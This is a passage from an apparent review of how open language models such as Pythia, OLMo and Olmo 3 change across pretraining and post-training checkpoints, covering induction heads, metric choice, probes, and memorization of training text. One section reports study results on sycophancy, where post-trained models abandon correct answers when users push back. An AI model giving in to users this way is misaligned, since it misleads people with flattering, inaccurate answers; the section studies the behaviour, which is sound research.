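Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. Getting better at predicting text in general lowers both losses, so the difference between them mostly reflects how much the extra 450 tokens help. The score is negative if they help.

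The internal measure is the induction score. A researcher takes *T* random tokens, repeats them, and runs the model on both copies. The token at position *T* + *i* is then the same as the one at position *i*, so an induction head should attend from *T* + *i* to *i* + 1, the token that came next the first time. The score is the head's average attention to that position:

induction score of head *h* = (1 / (*T* − 1)) Σ_i *A^h*_(*T*+*i*, *i*+1), for *i* from 1 to *T* − 1

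A perfect induction head scores 1. With 100 random tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores less than 0.01.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Before the change, the loss at position 500 was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at position 50. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.4 nats, which means the model typically gave the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, while the overall training loss showed only a small bump.

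Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning. They changed the architecture so that each attention key already included information about the preceding token, which an induction head normally gets from a head in an earlier layer. Barez and colleagues explain that one-layer models, which otherwise never develop in-context learning, then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the finished model relies on the head, so it can't provide this evidence.

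Individual heads may have changed gradually even though the overall change was abrupt. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads and together produced a sudden jump. Researchers should therefore plot each head's induction score, since a single total could hide the gradual changes.

### Which releases capture the change

Pythia has only one checkpoint between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400), at step 2,000. With the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 3,000, a researcher can show that induction heads formed in this period, but not whether they took 100 steps or 1,000 to form, or whether they formed before in-context learning improved.

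He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, list the public checkpoint suites they considered for a study of early training. The table adds each release's batch size or checkpoint spacing to their list. For OLMo 2, it includes only the checkpoints they used.

| Release | Checkpoints near the window, in tokens | Number between 2.5 and 5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion | 1 |
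| Dahiya and Blondin's rerun of Pythia 160M | Every 0.1 billion | 24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.6, 2.5, 2.9, 3.6, 3.8, 4.2 and 8.4 billion | 5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | None between the start and 4.2 billion | 1 at most |
| Amber | About every 3.6 billion | 1 at most |
| TinyLlama, a small open model | First at 10 billion | 0 |
| SmolLM3 | First at about 94 billion | 0 |

A study of TinyLlama or SmolLM3 would find induction heads already in place at the first checkpoint. OLMo 2 7B looks better than Pythia for watching them form, but its batches are twice as large, so it makes half as many weight updates per token. If induction heads need a certain number of updates, they would form after more tokens in OLMo 2, when its checkpoints are further apart. A researcher should locate the change with a rough first pass before relying on the training window found in other models.

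*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* had this problem when measuring how similarly models represent different languages. SmolLM3 already scored 0.81 out of 1 on one measure at its first checkpoint, so the study could not observe the start of the change. The 1.1B BLOOM model's score rose from 0.13 at step 10,000 to 0.79 at step 100,000, which the paper calls an abrupt transition. But the study had no checkpoint in between, and a steady rise over those 90,000 steps would have produced the same two scores.

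Duplicate files can also create false jumps. The ten identical BLOOM files that this paper discarded included steps 1,000 and 10,000 of the 1.7B model, so that model's earliest usable checkpoint was step 50,000. A researcher who kept both files would have seen no change between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and then possibly a sudden one. Comparing the files' checksums before starting avoids this.

### Word senses in Pythia

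Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, applied most of the procedure to how Pythia separates the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For 504 sentence pairs, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the word and tested how well this predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. Inside the model, they measured each head's attention from "lamb" to "marinated" or "friendly".

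They ran the smallest model, Pythia 14M, at all 154 checkpoints. The distances began to predict the ratings much better around steps 1,000 and 2,000. By step 2,000, they explained close to 15% of the variation in the ratings, the same as at the end of training. Two heads in layer 3 started attending to the disambiguating word at about the same time.

The shared timing is weak evidence, because much else changes in Pythia during these steps, including the learning rate. The two heads might also just attend to whatever word comes immediately before. Rivière and Trott checked for this by measuring attention to the previous word in general and inserting "kind of" between the two words. After such changes, the heads in the 14M model attended less reliably to the right word, while several in the 410M model still attended to it. Ablating the heads made both models worse at separating the senses,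 especially the smaller one. This shows that the trained models use these heads, but testing whether the heads' formation caused the improvement would require changing the training.

They also repeated the 14M analysis on all of the model's seeds. The 14M download was mislabelled, so differences between the main run and the other seeds probably reflect the training data as well as chance. A similar study at 410M would need to treat the two unstable runs separately.

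### The same algorithm in different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows whole circuits for simple tasks, including indirect object identification and greater-than, through all 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes acquired these abilities, and the types of component behind them, after similar numbers of tokens. Later in training, some heads lost their roles and others took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

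A researcher who follows only one head could conclude that a mechanism has disappeared when it has only moved to another head. They could also conclude that the mechanism is still in the same head when that head has changed roles. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some induction heads turn into function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task shown by the examples in a prompt. It is safer to score every head for every role at each checkpoint.

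The level of detail also affects how stable a model appears. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranked the parts of OLMoE by how much they contributed to the output and compared the rankings at neighbouring pretraining checkpoints. The typical correlation was 0.99 for whole experts and 0.94 for individual neurons. The small changes in the neuron rankings added up over pretraining, leaving a correlation of only 0.34 between the first and last checkpoints. Looking only at experts would have suggested that the model's organisation settled much earlier than it did.

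### Do models learn skills in the same order?

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* compared ten models from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families on 91 short tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. In the other 38, the model had to combine simple tasks, for example to turn "run" into "RUNNING". A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of the answers exactly right.

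The models learned the tasks in similar orders. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. The models learned copying first, then simple string changes, then grammar, translation and harder combinations. In 54 of 76 cases, they learned a combined task no earlier than its component tasks. In 19 cases they learned it before one component, and in three cases before both. All three involved picking out a first letter, so a problem with that test may partly explain them.

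The agreement depends heavily on how the paper defines learning. When a task counted as learned once a model reached 50% or 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and the lowest was 0.08. The paper argues that this definition is misleading, because a weak model can reach half of its own best score without being able to do the task. That is fair, but the fixed threshold probably exaggerates the agreement, because tasks that a model never learned all tied for last place, and two models that failed the same hard tasks therefore counted as agreeing.

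The checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, several times the length of the period in which induction heads form. The study is good evidence that models learn broad groups of skills in a similar order, but it can't show the order of skills that they learn within a few billion tokens of each other.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Exact-match accuracy can stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply, even when the model is learning steadily. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily during training. At 50% per token, the model gets the whole answer right only 0.1% of the time. At 80% this rises to 11%, and at 95% to 60%.

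Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that metrics of this kind explain the sudden abilities other researchers had reported in larger models. The same problem affects comparisons between checkpoints. In the study of 91 tasks, for example, the answer "GNINNUR" probably takes more tokens than "running", so exact matching would make the harder task appear to be learned later even if the model learned every token at the same rate.

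Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all. Other researchers have found sharp changes within single training runs in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internals. One of these continuous measures is the in-context learning score, which is the difference between two losses and has no threshold. A researcher who sees accuracy jump should therefore also plot the log-probability of the correct answer. If the log-probability rises smoothly, the researcher can infer little about the mechanism from the jump in accuracy.

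### When a model's outputs lag behind its internals

Log-probabilities have a problem of their own, because they depend on the unembedding matrix, which the model is also still learning. If *h* is the final vector at a position and *w* is the row of the matrix for some token, the token's logit is *h · w*. Between two checkpoints, it changes by

Δ*h · w* + *h ·* Δ*w* + Δ*h ·* Δ*w*

The first term comes from the network below the matrix and the second from the matrix itself. The logit alone doesn't show which of them changed.

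He and colleagues separated what a model represents from what it outputs, using prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" and not "is". By step 512 of Pythia 6.9B's training, a probe on the final vector could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between the two verbs was still no better than chance. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the model learned this distinction later than it did.

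They also combined the vectors from one checkpoint with the unembedding matrix from another. For Pythia 1B at step 256, the matrix from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.5 nats on a collection of Wikipedia text. But nearly 98% of the tokens were in languages other than English, and those languages make up very little of Pythia's training data. On English text, the best replacement matrix lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats, and the one from step 1,000 raised it. The lag in next-word prediction was therefore small in English, the language Pythia mainly learned.

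To see how the matrix develops, He and colleagues followed sparse features across 32 checkpoints. They trained one sparse autoencoder on all the checkpoints together, because features from separately trained autoencoders would be hard to match up. Each feature applies to a group of tokens and has a separate direction and strength at every checkpoint, so a researcher can watch it grow or fade. Unlike most sparse autoencoders, this one uses only the model's weights, not text.

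In three Pythia sizes, the features changed most between steps 512 and 1,600. In the 160M model, the rows of the matrix also separated all 35 word categories tested, such as animal nouns, by step 1,000. In OLMo 2 7B, the largest change came at a similar point in training, but it couldn't be clearly distinguished from chance.

The choice of checkpoints strongly affected how individual features appeared to develop. In the main analysis of Pythia 1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then faded. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. They also found what appears to be a faulty file at step 116,000. With the final vectors held fixed at step 47,000, the loss was 2.50 nats using the matrix from step 102,000, 5.55 using the one from step 116,000 and 2.95 using the one from step 130,000. Anyone who uses the step-116,000 checkpoint should compare it with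 its neighbours before reporting a late change.

He and colleagues then trained 31M-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in the original order and from the same starting weights. They gave the unembedding matrix a different learning rate in each run.

| Learning rate of the unembedding matrix | Step at which the typical feature peaked | Step by which outputs caught up with the probe |
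|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 128 | 2,048 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 |
| Four times normal | 32 | 1,024 |

The faster unembedding matrix also lowered the loss by 1.2 nats after 0.27 billion tokens, but the final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. Two models can therefore appear to learn a skill at different times largely because one has a faster unembedding matrix. The experiment had only one run for each setting. The matrix also holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia 1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

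These results make the timing of induction heads harder to interpret, because the unembedding matrix is still changing fast when induction heads start to form. The induction score measures attention patterns directly, but the in-context learning score depends on the model's outputs. If the induction score rises slightly before the in-context learning score, the unembedding matrix may account for part of the delay.

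### Predicting a change in advance

Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before changes in behaviour is retrospective. Researchers usually work out the mechanism in a finished model, design a measure for it, and apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. They already know the ability appeared, and they can try several measures until one rises before the behaviour changes.

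The study of 91 tasks averaged a model's activations for each task over prompts that the model answered correctly. It then estimated the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks with similar averages. These estimates explained 68–84% of the variation, depending on the model. The method needs the other tasks' accuracy at the same checkpoints, so it can fill in a missing curve but can't predict what will happen later in the run.

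For a stricter test, a researcher could choose a measure and a threshold using one Pythia seed, then write down when the ability should appear in the others before examining them. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) forecast behaviour without needing to know the mechanism. They fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. From the size of this shift, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. A forecast based on internal measures would have to do better than this to be worth the extra work.

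## Comparing a model before and after each stage of post-training

Post-training uses far less computation than pretraining but changes a model's behaviour a great deal, and some developers release the model after each stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* used such releases to measure how closely models match a user's spelling. A score of 0 means a model uses British spelling equally often when answering British and American versions of a request, and 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.058 after preference training and 0.060 after reinforcement learning.

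Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the difference between consecutive checkpoints is the effect of a single stage. In this case, the first two stages each lowered the score by a similar amount, and reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. A researcher with only the base model and the final chat version would see the score fall from 0.171 to 0.060 but couldn't tell which stages caused the drop.

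Later training can also reverse the effects of earlier stages, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss changes in between. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, after supervised fine-tuning, 78.6 after preference training and 74.2 after reinforcement learning. Ai2 then continued the reinforcement learning for another three weeks, and the score fell back to 69.1.

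### Two kinds of sycophancy

Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one, a behaviour called sycophancy. Many researchers blame preference training, since people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, but others have found sycophancy in base models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the origin of the behaviour in 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints cover every stage of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, but only the base and final versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

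The models answered multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. Yao and colleagues varied who made the claim and how confidently. They then read the probabilities of the answer letters and calculated two quantities:

gap = log *p*(model's own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. A push of 3 is enough to overturn a gap of 2 but not a gap of 10, so a model that rarely switches may be as easily influenced as one that often does. Post-training made the models' preference for their top answer over the runner-up about two to twenty times as large, while their accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. Counting switched answers would therefore make the post-trained models look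 less sycophantic than they are.

As measured by the push, the base models already deferred to claims in the prompt. For example, a professor influenced them more than a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each of five pairs of base and final models on four datasets, and the difference had the same direction in both models in 196 of the 200 cases. But much of the push came from just mentioning a letter. "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B.

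In a second test, the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their correct answers. The final versions changed more than half of the correct answers with the smallest gaps, and between 6% and 52% of those with the largest. Post-trained checkpoints changed their answers even more often when the user named a wrong alternative. When "I think the answer is B" came after the model's answer, they changed their answers to 61–100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when it came before the question.

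The study provides good evidence that post-training makes models give in more often in conversation, but weaker evidence about which stage is responsible. The OLMo 2 base model couldn't be scored because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. The claim that the behaviour appears at supervised fine-tuning therefore rests on one comparison, between the Llama 3.1 base model and the first Tülu 3 checkpoint. After that, preference training made Tülu 3 give in less often and OLMo 2 more often. The Llama 3.1 base model also gave in, switching about half the time when the user named an alternative, however large the gap. The study covers only single-letter answers and two-turn conversations, so it provides little evidence about models that reason before they answer.

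### What a model represents and what it answers

Post-training can change a model's answers by changing what the model represents about the input, or only how it turns that information into an answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this by comparing probe predictions with the models' own answers, using six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI, using 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

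The score for each text was the log-probability of answering "AI" minus that of answering "human". Laubrock summarized the scores with a measure from psychology called sensitivity:

*d′* = √2 · *z*(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and *z* converts that probability into standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means the model ranks the texts no better than chance, and a negative value means it tends to score human texts higher than AI texts. A model that calls every text human can still have a high *d′* if it is less sure of that answer for the AI texts.

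Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median *d′* of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The *d′* values for the models' answers were mostly near zero, and many were negative. Post-training lowered these values in 14 of 18 comparisons, with an average change of −0.34.

Laubrock also asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, and post-training helped on this task. Probes on every base model separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but several of these models didn't use this information in their answers.

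| Model and task | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, authorship of summaries | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, authorship of summaries | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| OLMo 2 7B, negated statements | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, negated statements | −0.88 | 4.54 (the maximum) | 4.54 |

In all four rows, nearly all of the change came during supervised fine-tuning. There were exceptions elsewhere; for example, preference training was the only stage at which Olmo 3 Instruct got worse at judging the chats.

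Stage-by-stage releases also let researchers patch activations from one checkpoint into another. Laubrock ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and copied activations between them at chosen positions. For the authorship of summaries, the copying was done at layer 16 of 32. Copying activations at the text itself changed almost nothing, but copying the base model's activations at the positions after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue, raised the fine-tuned Apertus model's *d′* from −0.04 to 0.41, about the base model's level. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model used the text to answer the question.

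The results for negated statements do not fully fit this account. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's activations at the statement into the base model produced 82% of the improvement when done at layer 12. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement, not just how it answered. In Apertus, the same kind of patch produced at most 23%.

Combining parts of two checkpoints can also create effects that neither has. Laubrock built a model from the first eight layers of the Apertus base model and the remaining layers of the fine-tuned one. Its *d′* on the summaries was 0.59, higher than either original's. This result shows that the early layers matter, but not that the original models compute the difference there.

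### The three Olmo 3 lines

All of the Olmo 3 7B Think, Instruct and RL-Zero models descend from one base model, so differences between them can't come from pretraining. But the three lines don't all branch off at the same point. Ettinger and colleagues began Instruct's supervised fine-tuning from the Think model that had already completed its own. A researcher therefore has to choose the starting checkpoint carefully:

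| Starting checkpoint | Later checkpoint | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Think, after supervised fine-tuning | Training on written-out reasoning |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | Further training on direct answers |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | Think, after preference training | Preference training |
| Base | RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only |

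In Laubrock's results for the newspaper segments, *d′* fell from 0.60 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.08 for the intermediate Think checkpoint, and then to −0.28 for Instruct after supervised fine-tuning. More than half of the fall happened before the Instruct data was used, which a comparison of only the first and last of these checkpoints would not show.

The two lines can also acquire the same ability at different stages. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Think scored 77.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 75.9 after preference training and 88.2 after reinforcement learning. Instruct scored 81.7 after its supervised fine-tuning and about 86 at the end. Reinforcement learning therefore produced all of Think's improvement after supervised fine-tuning, but only about half of Instruct's improvement over their shared checkpoint.

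RL-Zero lets researchers test whether reinforcement learning can produce a behaviour without the other post-training stages. Comparing it with the final Think model is less informative because RL-Zero also used different mathematics problems and simpler prompts. Ettinger and colleagues chose the simpler prompts because the base model did much worse with the usual chat format.

The Olmo 3 base model already judged all of Laubrock's negated statements correctly, possibly because its mid-training data included instructions and reasoning. Running the same test on the last checkpoint before mid-training would show whether mid-training was responsible.

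### Separating the method from the data

Every stage changes the training data as well as the training method. Ai2's preference training for Olmo 3 Instruct used about 260,000 prompts, some in multi-turn conversations. In many of the preference pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred reply and a much smaller one wrote the rejected reply. If Instruct became more likely to give in to users at this stage, the cause could be preference training in general or something particular to these examples.

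Repeating a stage with different data can help separate these explanations. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news articles labelled as human or AI. Every run used the same method, but the labels were correct in some runs and random in others.

| Test texts | *d′* with correct labels | *d′* with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| News articles like those in training | 4.28 | 0.13 |
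| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

A small amount of data was enough to make the answers much better or somewhat worse. Answers about chats got worse because the features that distinguish AI news from human news don't distinguish chats in the same way. But the experiment doesn't explain why Ai2's fine-tuning made OLMo 2 worse at judging authorship. Training on the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce that decline, perhaps because Laubrock used only 2% of the original conversations and trained a small set of added weights. Tracing a change to individual training examples requires other methods.

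### Prompts, templates and single runs

Chat models normally receive text in a template that marks the user's and assistant's turns, while base models don't, so testing each in its usual format mixes the effect of the template with that of the training. Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint in both formats and found that the format made a large difference for some models. Mistral Instruct's top answer typically led by 5–8 logits with a plain prompt and 14–16 in the chat template.

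Using one plain prompt for every checkpoint avoids this problem but creates another, since some base models rarely answer in the requested form. In Laubrock's truth tests, the Gemma 3 base models put only 18–32% of their probability on "True" and "False". Results also depend on the prompt's wording. Only 8 of Laubrock's 18 authorship comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts tested, so the average decline is more trustworthy than the result for any one model and type of text.

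A released checkpoint also usually comes from a single run of each stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* repeated OLMo 2 1B's preference training four times with 60,000 added pairs that rewarded replying in the user's dialect. The gains were 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027. The largest was at least three times each of the others, so a researcher who had only that run would have overestimated the effect.

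Developers compare training runs and choose which one to release. Ai2 tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for Olmo 3 Instruct's preference training, then chose a model using benchmarks, reply length and informal "vibe tests". It also started reinforcement learning from two preference-trained candidates and kept one of the resulting models. Researchers should confirm that the final model was trained from the released preference checkpoint before attributing a difference between them to reinforcement learning.

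### What a second lineage adds

A lineage is a base model together with the checkpoints trained from it. Repeating a study on a second lineage tests whether a result depends on one developer's choices, but the two lineages may share training data. According to Laubrock, OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning used the Tülu 3 data. Comparing Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 can therefore help show what similar fine-tuning does to different base models, but if both acquire a behaviour at that stage, the shared data could be the reason.

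Apertus 1.5 is a more independent check because it comes from a different developer, uses different fine-tuning data, and has reinforcement learning before preference training instead of after it. Its judgments of the textbook summaries got worse at supervised fine-tuning and barely changed afterwards, as OLMo 2's did, so the result is less likely to depend on the order of the later stages. Fine-tuning also fixed both models' errors on negated statements but changed their internal processing at different positions, so models that behave alike may not share a mechanism.

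With more lineages, researchers can treat each one as one observation and see how often a result recurs. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven lineages, including Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Copies of each checkpoint played 200-round games in which they could cooperate or act selfishly. Letting the models see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two reduced cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after later training. At each post-trained stage, the decline was larger than the base model's in six of the seven lineages. The later training was preference training in some lineages and reinforcement learning in others, so the averages can't separate the effects of those two methods.

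## Studying memorization when the training sequences are known

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, including software licences, Bible verses and occasionally personal details. When a model is fully open, researchers can measure how often this happens by comparing its output with its training data.

### The extraction test

Most of this research relies on one test. A researcher gives the model the first *k* tokens of a training sequence and lets it continue, always choosing the most probable next token. If the continuation matches the original exactly for a set number of tokens, the sequence is extractable. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, used 32 tokens as the prompt and the next 32 as the target, and gave each Pythia sequence a score:

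memorization score = (number of positions where the generated and true tokens match) / 32

A passage counts as extractable only if the model gets all 32 tokens right, for a score of 1. If it gets 31 right, the score is 0.97 and the passage doesn't count. One extra word near the start puts every later token in the wrong position, so the score can fall close to zero even though the text is nearly the same. One passage that passes the test comes from a US court opinion about summary judgment.

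Without the true training text, a researcher running this test can't tell a memorized passage from a plausible invention, be sure that the prompt uses tokens the model was trained on, or calculate how often extraction fails. Studies of GPT-2 usually take their sequences from OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's data, so a passage that GPT-2 fails to reproduce may never have been in its training set.

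Running a model on all its training text takes about a third of the computation used to train it. Biderman and colleagues therefore tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, or about 3% of the text. The deduplicated 12B model reproduced about 1.9 million of these openings, or between 1% and 2%.

EleutherAI published the list of extractable sequences, and many later studies use it. But in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) couldn't reproduce 10–20% of the sequences they sampled. The outputs differed in only a few tokens, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Researchers who use the list should first rerun the test on their own machines.

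### Position in training

Because Pythia's data order is public, researchers can test whether a model memorizes more of what it read late in training. In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues expected that it would, since the model has had less time to absorb late text into its more general knowledge. They split the training data into consecutive batches of 512 sequences and counted the extractable sequences in each. If position makes no difference, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of finding *n* extractable sequences in a batch is

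P(*n*) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / *n*!

where λ is the average number per batch. The 12B model's counts fitted this distribution very well, both with and without deduplication. Biderman and colleagues concluded that developers can't prevent memorization by moving sensitive text to the beginning or end of training. They still suggested putting it at the beginning, so that developers could check an early checkpoint and stop the run if the model had memorized it.

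The fit is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. It compares the overall spread of the counts and ignores the order of the batches, so it could miss a slight rise during training.

### Forecasting what a large model will memorize

A developer whose dataset contains patient records, for example, would like to know before an expensive training run whether the final model will memorize them. Biderman, Prashanth and their co-authors tested two cheap predictors for Pythia 12B: smaller models, and early checkpoints of the 12B model itself. They judged the predictions by two measures:

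precision = sequences both models memorized / sequences the predictor memorized

recall = sequences both models memorized / sequences the final 12B model memorized

The costs in this table are estimates based on the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

| Predictor | Cost relative to the full 12B run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, fully trained | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
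| 1.4B, fully trained | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 12B, 16% of the way through | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 6.9B, fully trained | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B, 58% of the way through | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12B, 86% of the way through | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

Suppose the 12B model will memorize 1,000 sensitive passages. The 70M model would identify 197 of them and miss the other 803, despite its high precision. Its precision is high because a large model memorizes almost everything a small one does.

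Recall matters more here because a miss does more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm leads the developer to abandon a cheap test run or remove some text unnecessarily, while a miss leaves them paying for a full run that produces a model that leaks patient records. Biderman and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a small model's failure to memorize a passage. They found that for a developer who can spend at least a tenth of the full run's cost, the smallest model trained for that amount was the best predictor, and the table shows the same pattern. Because of a coding error, an early draft of their paper gave much higher recall for the partly trained models, so some citations may repeat the wrong figures.

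Eichin and colleagues got better early predictions by also measuring how a sequence's loss responds to weight updates. At step 10,000 of Pythia 1B's training, a classifier using the loss alone was 84.4% accurate at predicting which sequences the final model would memorize. Adding the other measurements raised accuracy to 90.6%. For the 6.9B model, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%.

These accuracies come from 128 sequences, half of them memorized. In the full training data, only 1–2% of sequences are extractable. If the 90.6% classifier made errors at the same rate on the full data, it would wrongly flag several sequences for every one it flagged correctly. A developer checking a short list of sensitive passages might accept that, but the classifier would be a poor way to search the whole dataset.

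### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Extractable text includes licences that appear thousands of times and lists of consecutive numbers that a model could continue without having read them. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the sequences that the deduplicated Pythia models memorized into three kinds:

| Kind | Rule | Example | Count in 70M | Count in 12B |
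|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | More than five copies in the Pile | The court opinion on summary judgment (86 copies) | 362,550 | 1,566,369 |
| Reconstruction | A repeating or counting pattern | The numbers from 181 to 202 | 30,430 | 55,114 |
| Recollection | Everything else | A description of Revava, an Israeli settlement (2 copies) | 18,468 | 249,733 |

Recitation is by far the most common form of memorization, but recollection grows fastest with model size. The 12B model has 13.5 times as many recollected sequences as the 70M model and 4.3 times as many recited ones. The smallest model already handles simple patterns nearly as well as the largest, so the number of reconstructed sequences less than doubles.

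Prashanth and colleagues also report a sudden rise in reconstruction near the end of the 12B model's training, from 3.0% to 4.1% of extractable sequences, and suggest that the model had learned more complex patterns. Their own counts don't support this, because they give 2.9% for the final model, slightly lower than at the previous checkpoint.

Prashanth and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to predict each kind of memorization. Extra copies made a rare sequence more likely to be memorized, but copies beyond the fifth made little difference. Rare tokens made recollection less likely. An unusual prompt made recitation and recollection more likely, probably because it appears in the data with only one continuation and so identifies the passage. In all three kinds, the language model was more likely to memorize continuations to which it assigned high probability, but this is partly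 circular, since memorizing a text also raises the probability the model assigns to it.

Fitting a separate predictive model to each of the three kinds of memorization gave more accurate predictions than fitting one to all of them, although precision was low for recollection. This supports using the categories to predict memorization, but it doesn't show that the language model uses a different mechanism for each.

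Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested for different mechanisms by training image-recognition networks on Pythia's attention patterns. The networks sorted sequences into the three kinds plus unmemorized text. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 64.7% on the worst category. Many recollected sequences had attention patterns like those of the other two kinds. Dentan and colleagues proposed a simpler division into text the model can largely guess from the prompt, text it recalls, and unmemorized text. With these categories, the lowest F1 was 89.0%. Three categories are easier to sort than four, but the advantage remained after an adjustment for chance.

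They conclude that memorization after only a few exposures may be an illusion, because many apparently rare passages have near-copies elsewhere in the data. However, the networks' only input was attention weights, averaged or maximized over all heads in a layer. If recollection and recitation differ mainly in the MLP blocks, this method would miss the difference.

### Looking for memorized text inside the model

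Several researchers have tried to find the components responsible for memorization. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) studied a small GPT-Neo model, an earlier EleutherAI release. Several of its analyses pointed to the same attention head, head 2 in layer 1. This head responded strongly to distinctive words in a memorized paragraph, such as "Washington", and less to the ordinary words around them.

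Eichin and colleagues looked at how such memories form in Pythia. At each checkpoint they simulated one training update that included the memorized sequence, then measured its effect as

effect on the sequence's loss = −‖*g*‖ ‖*u*‖ cos(*g*, *u*)

Here *g* gives how the loss changes with each weight, and *u* is the amount the update subtracts from each weight. Their cosine, called the alignment, is positive when the update makes the sequence more predictable. In Pythia 1B, the alignment between a sequence and its own update was about 0.3–0.4 for recited text, 0.25 for recollected text and 0.18 for unmemorized text.

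From about step 256 onwards, updates from other training data worked against the recited sequences but had almost no average effect on the recollected ones. Some text may need many copies to be memorized because other data keeps overwriting what the model learned from it, and each new copy restores what was lost. The recollected sequences seem to depend on the weights in ways that other text disturbs less.

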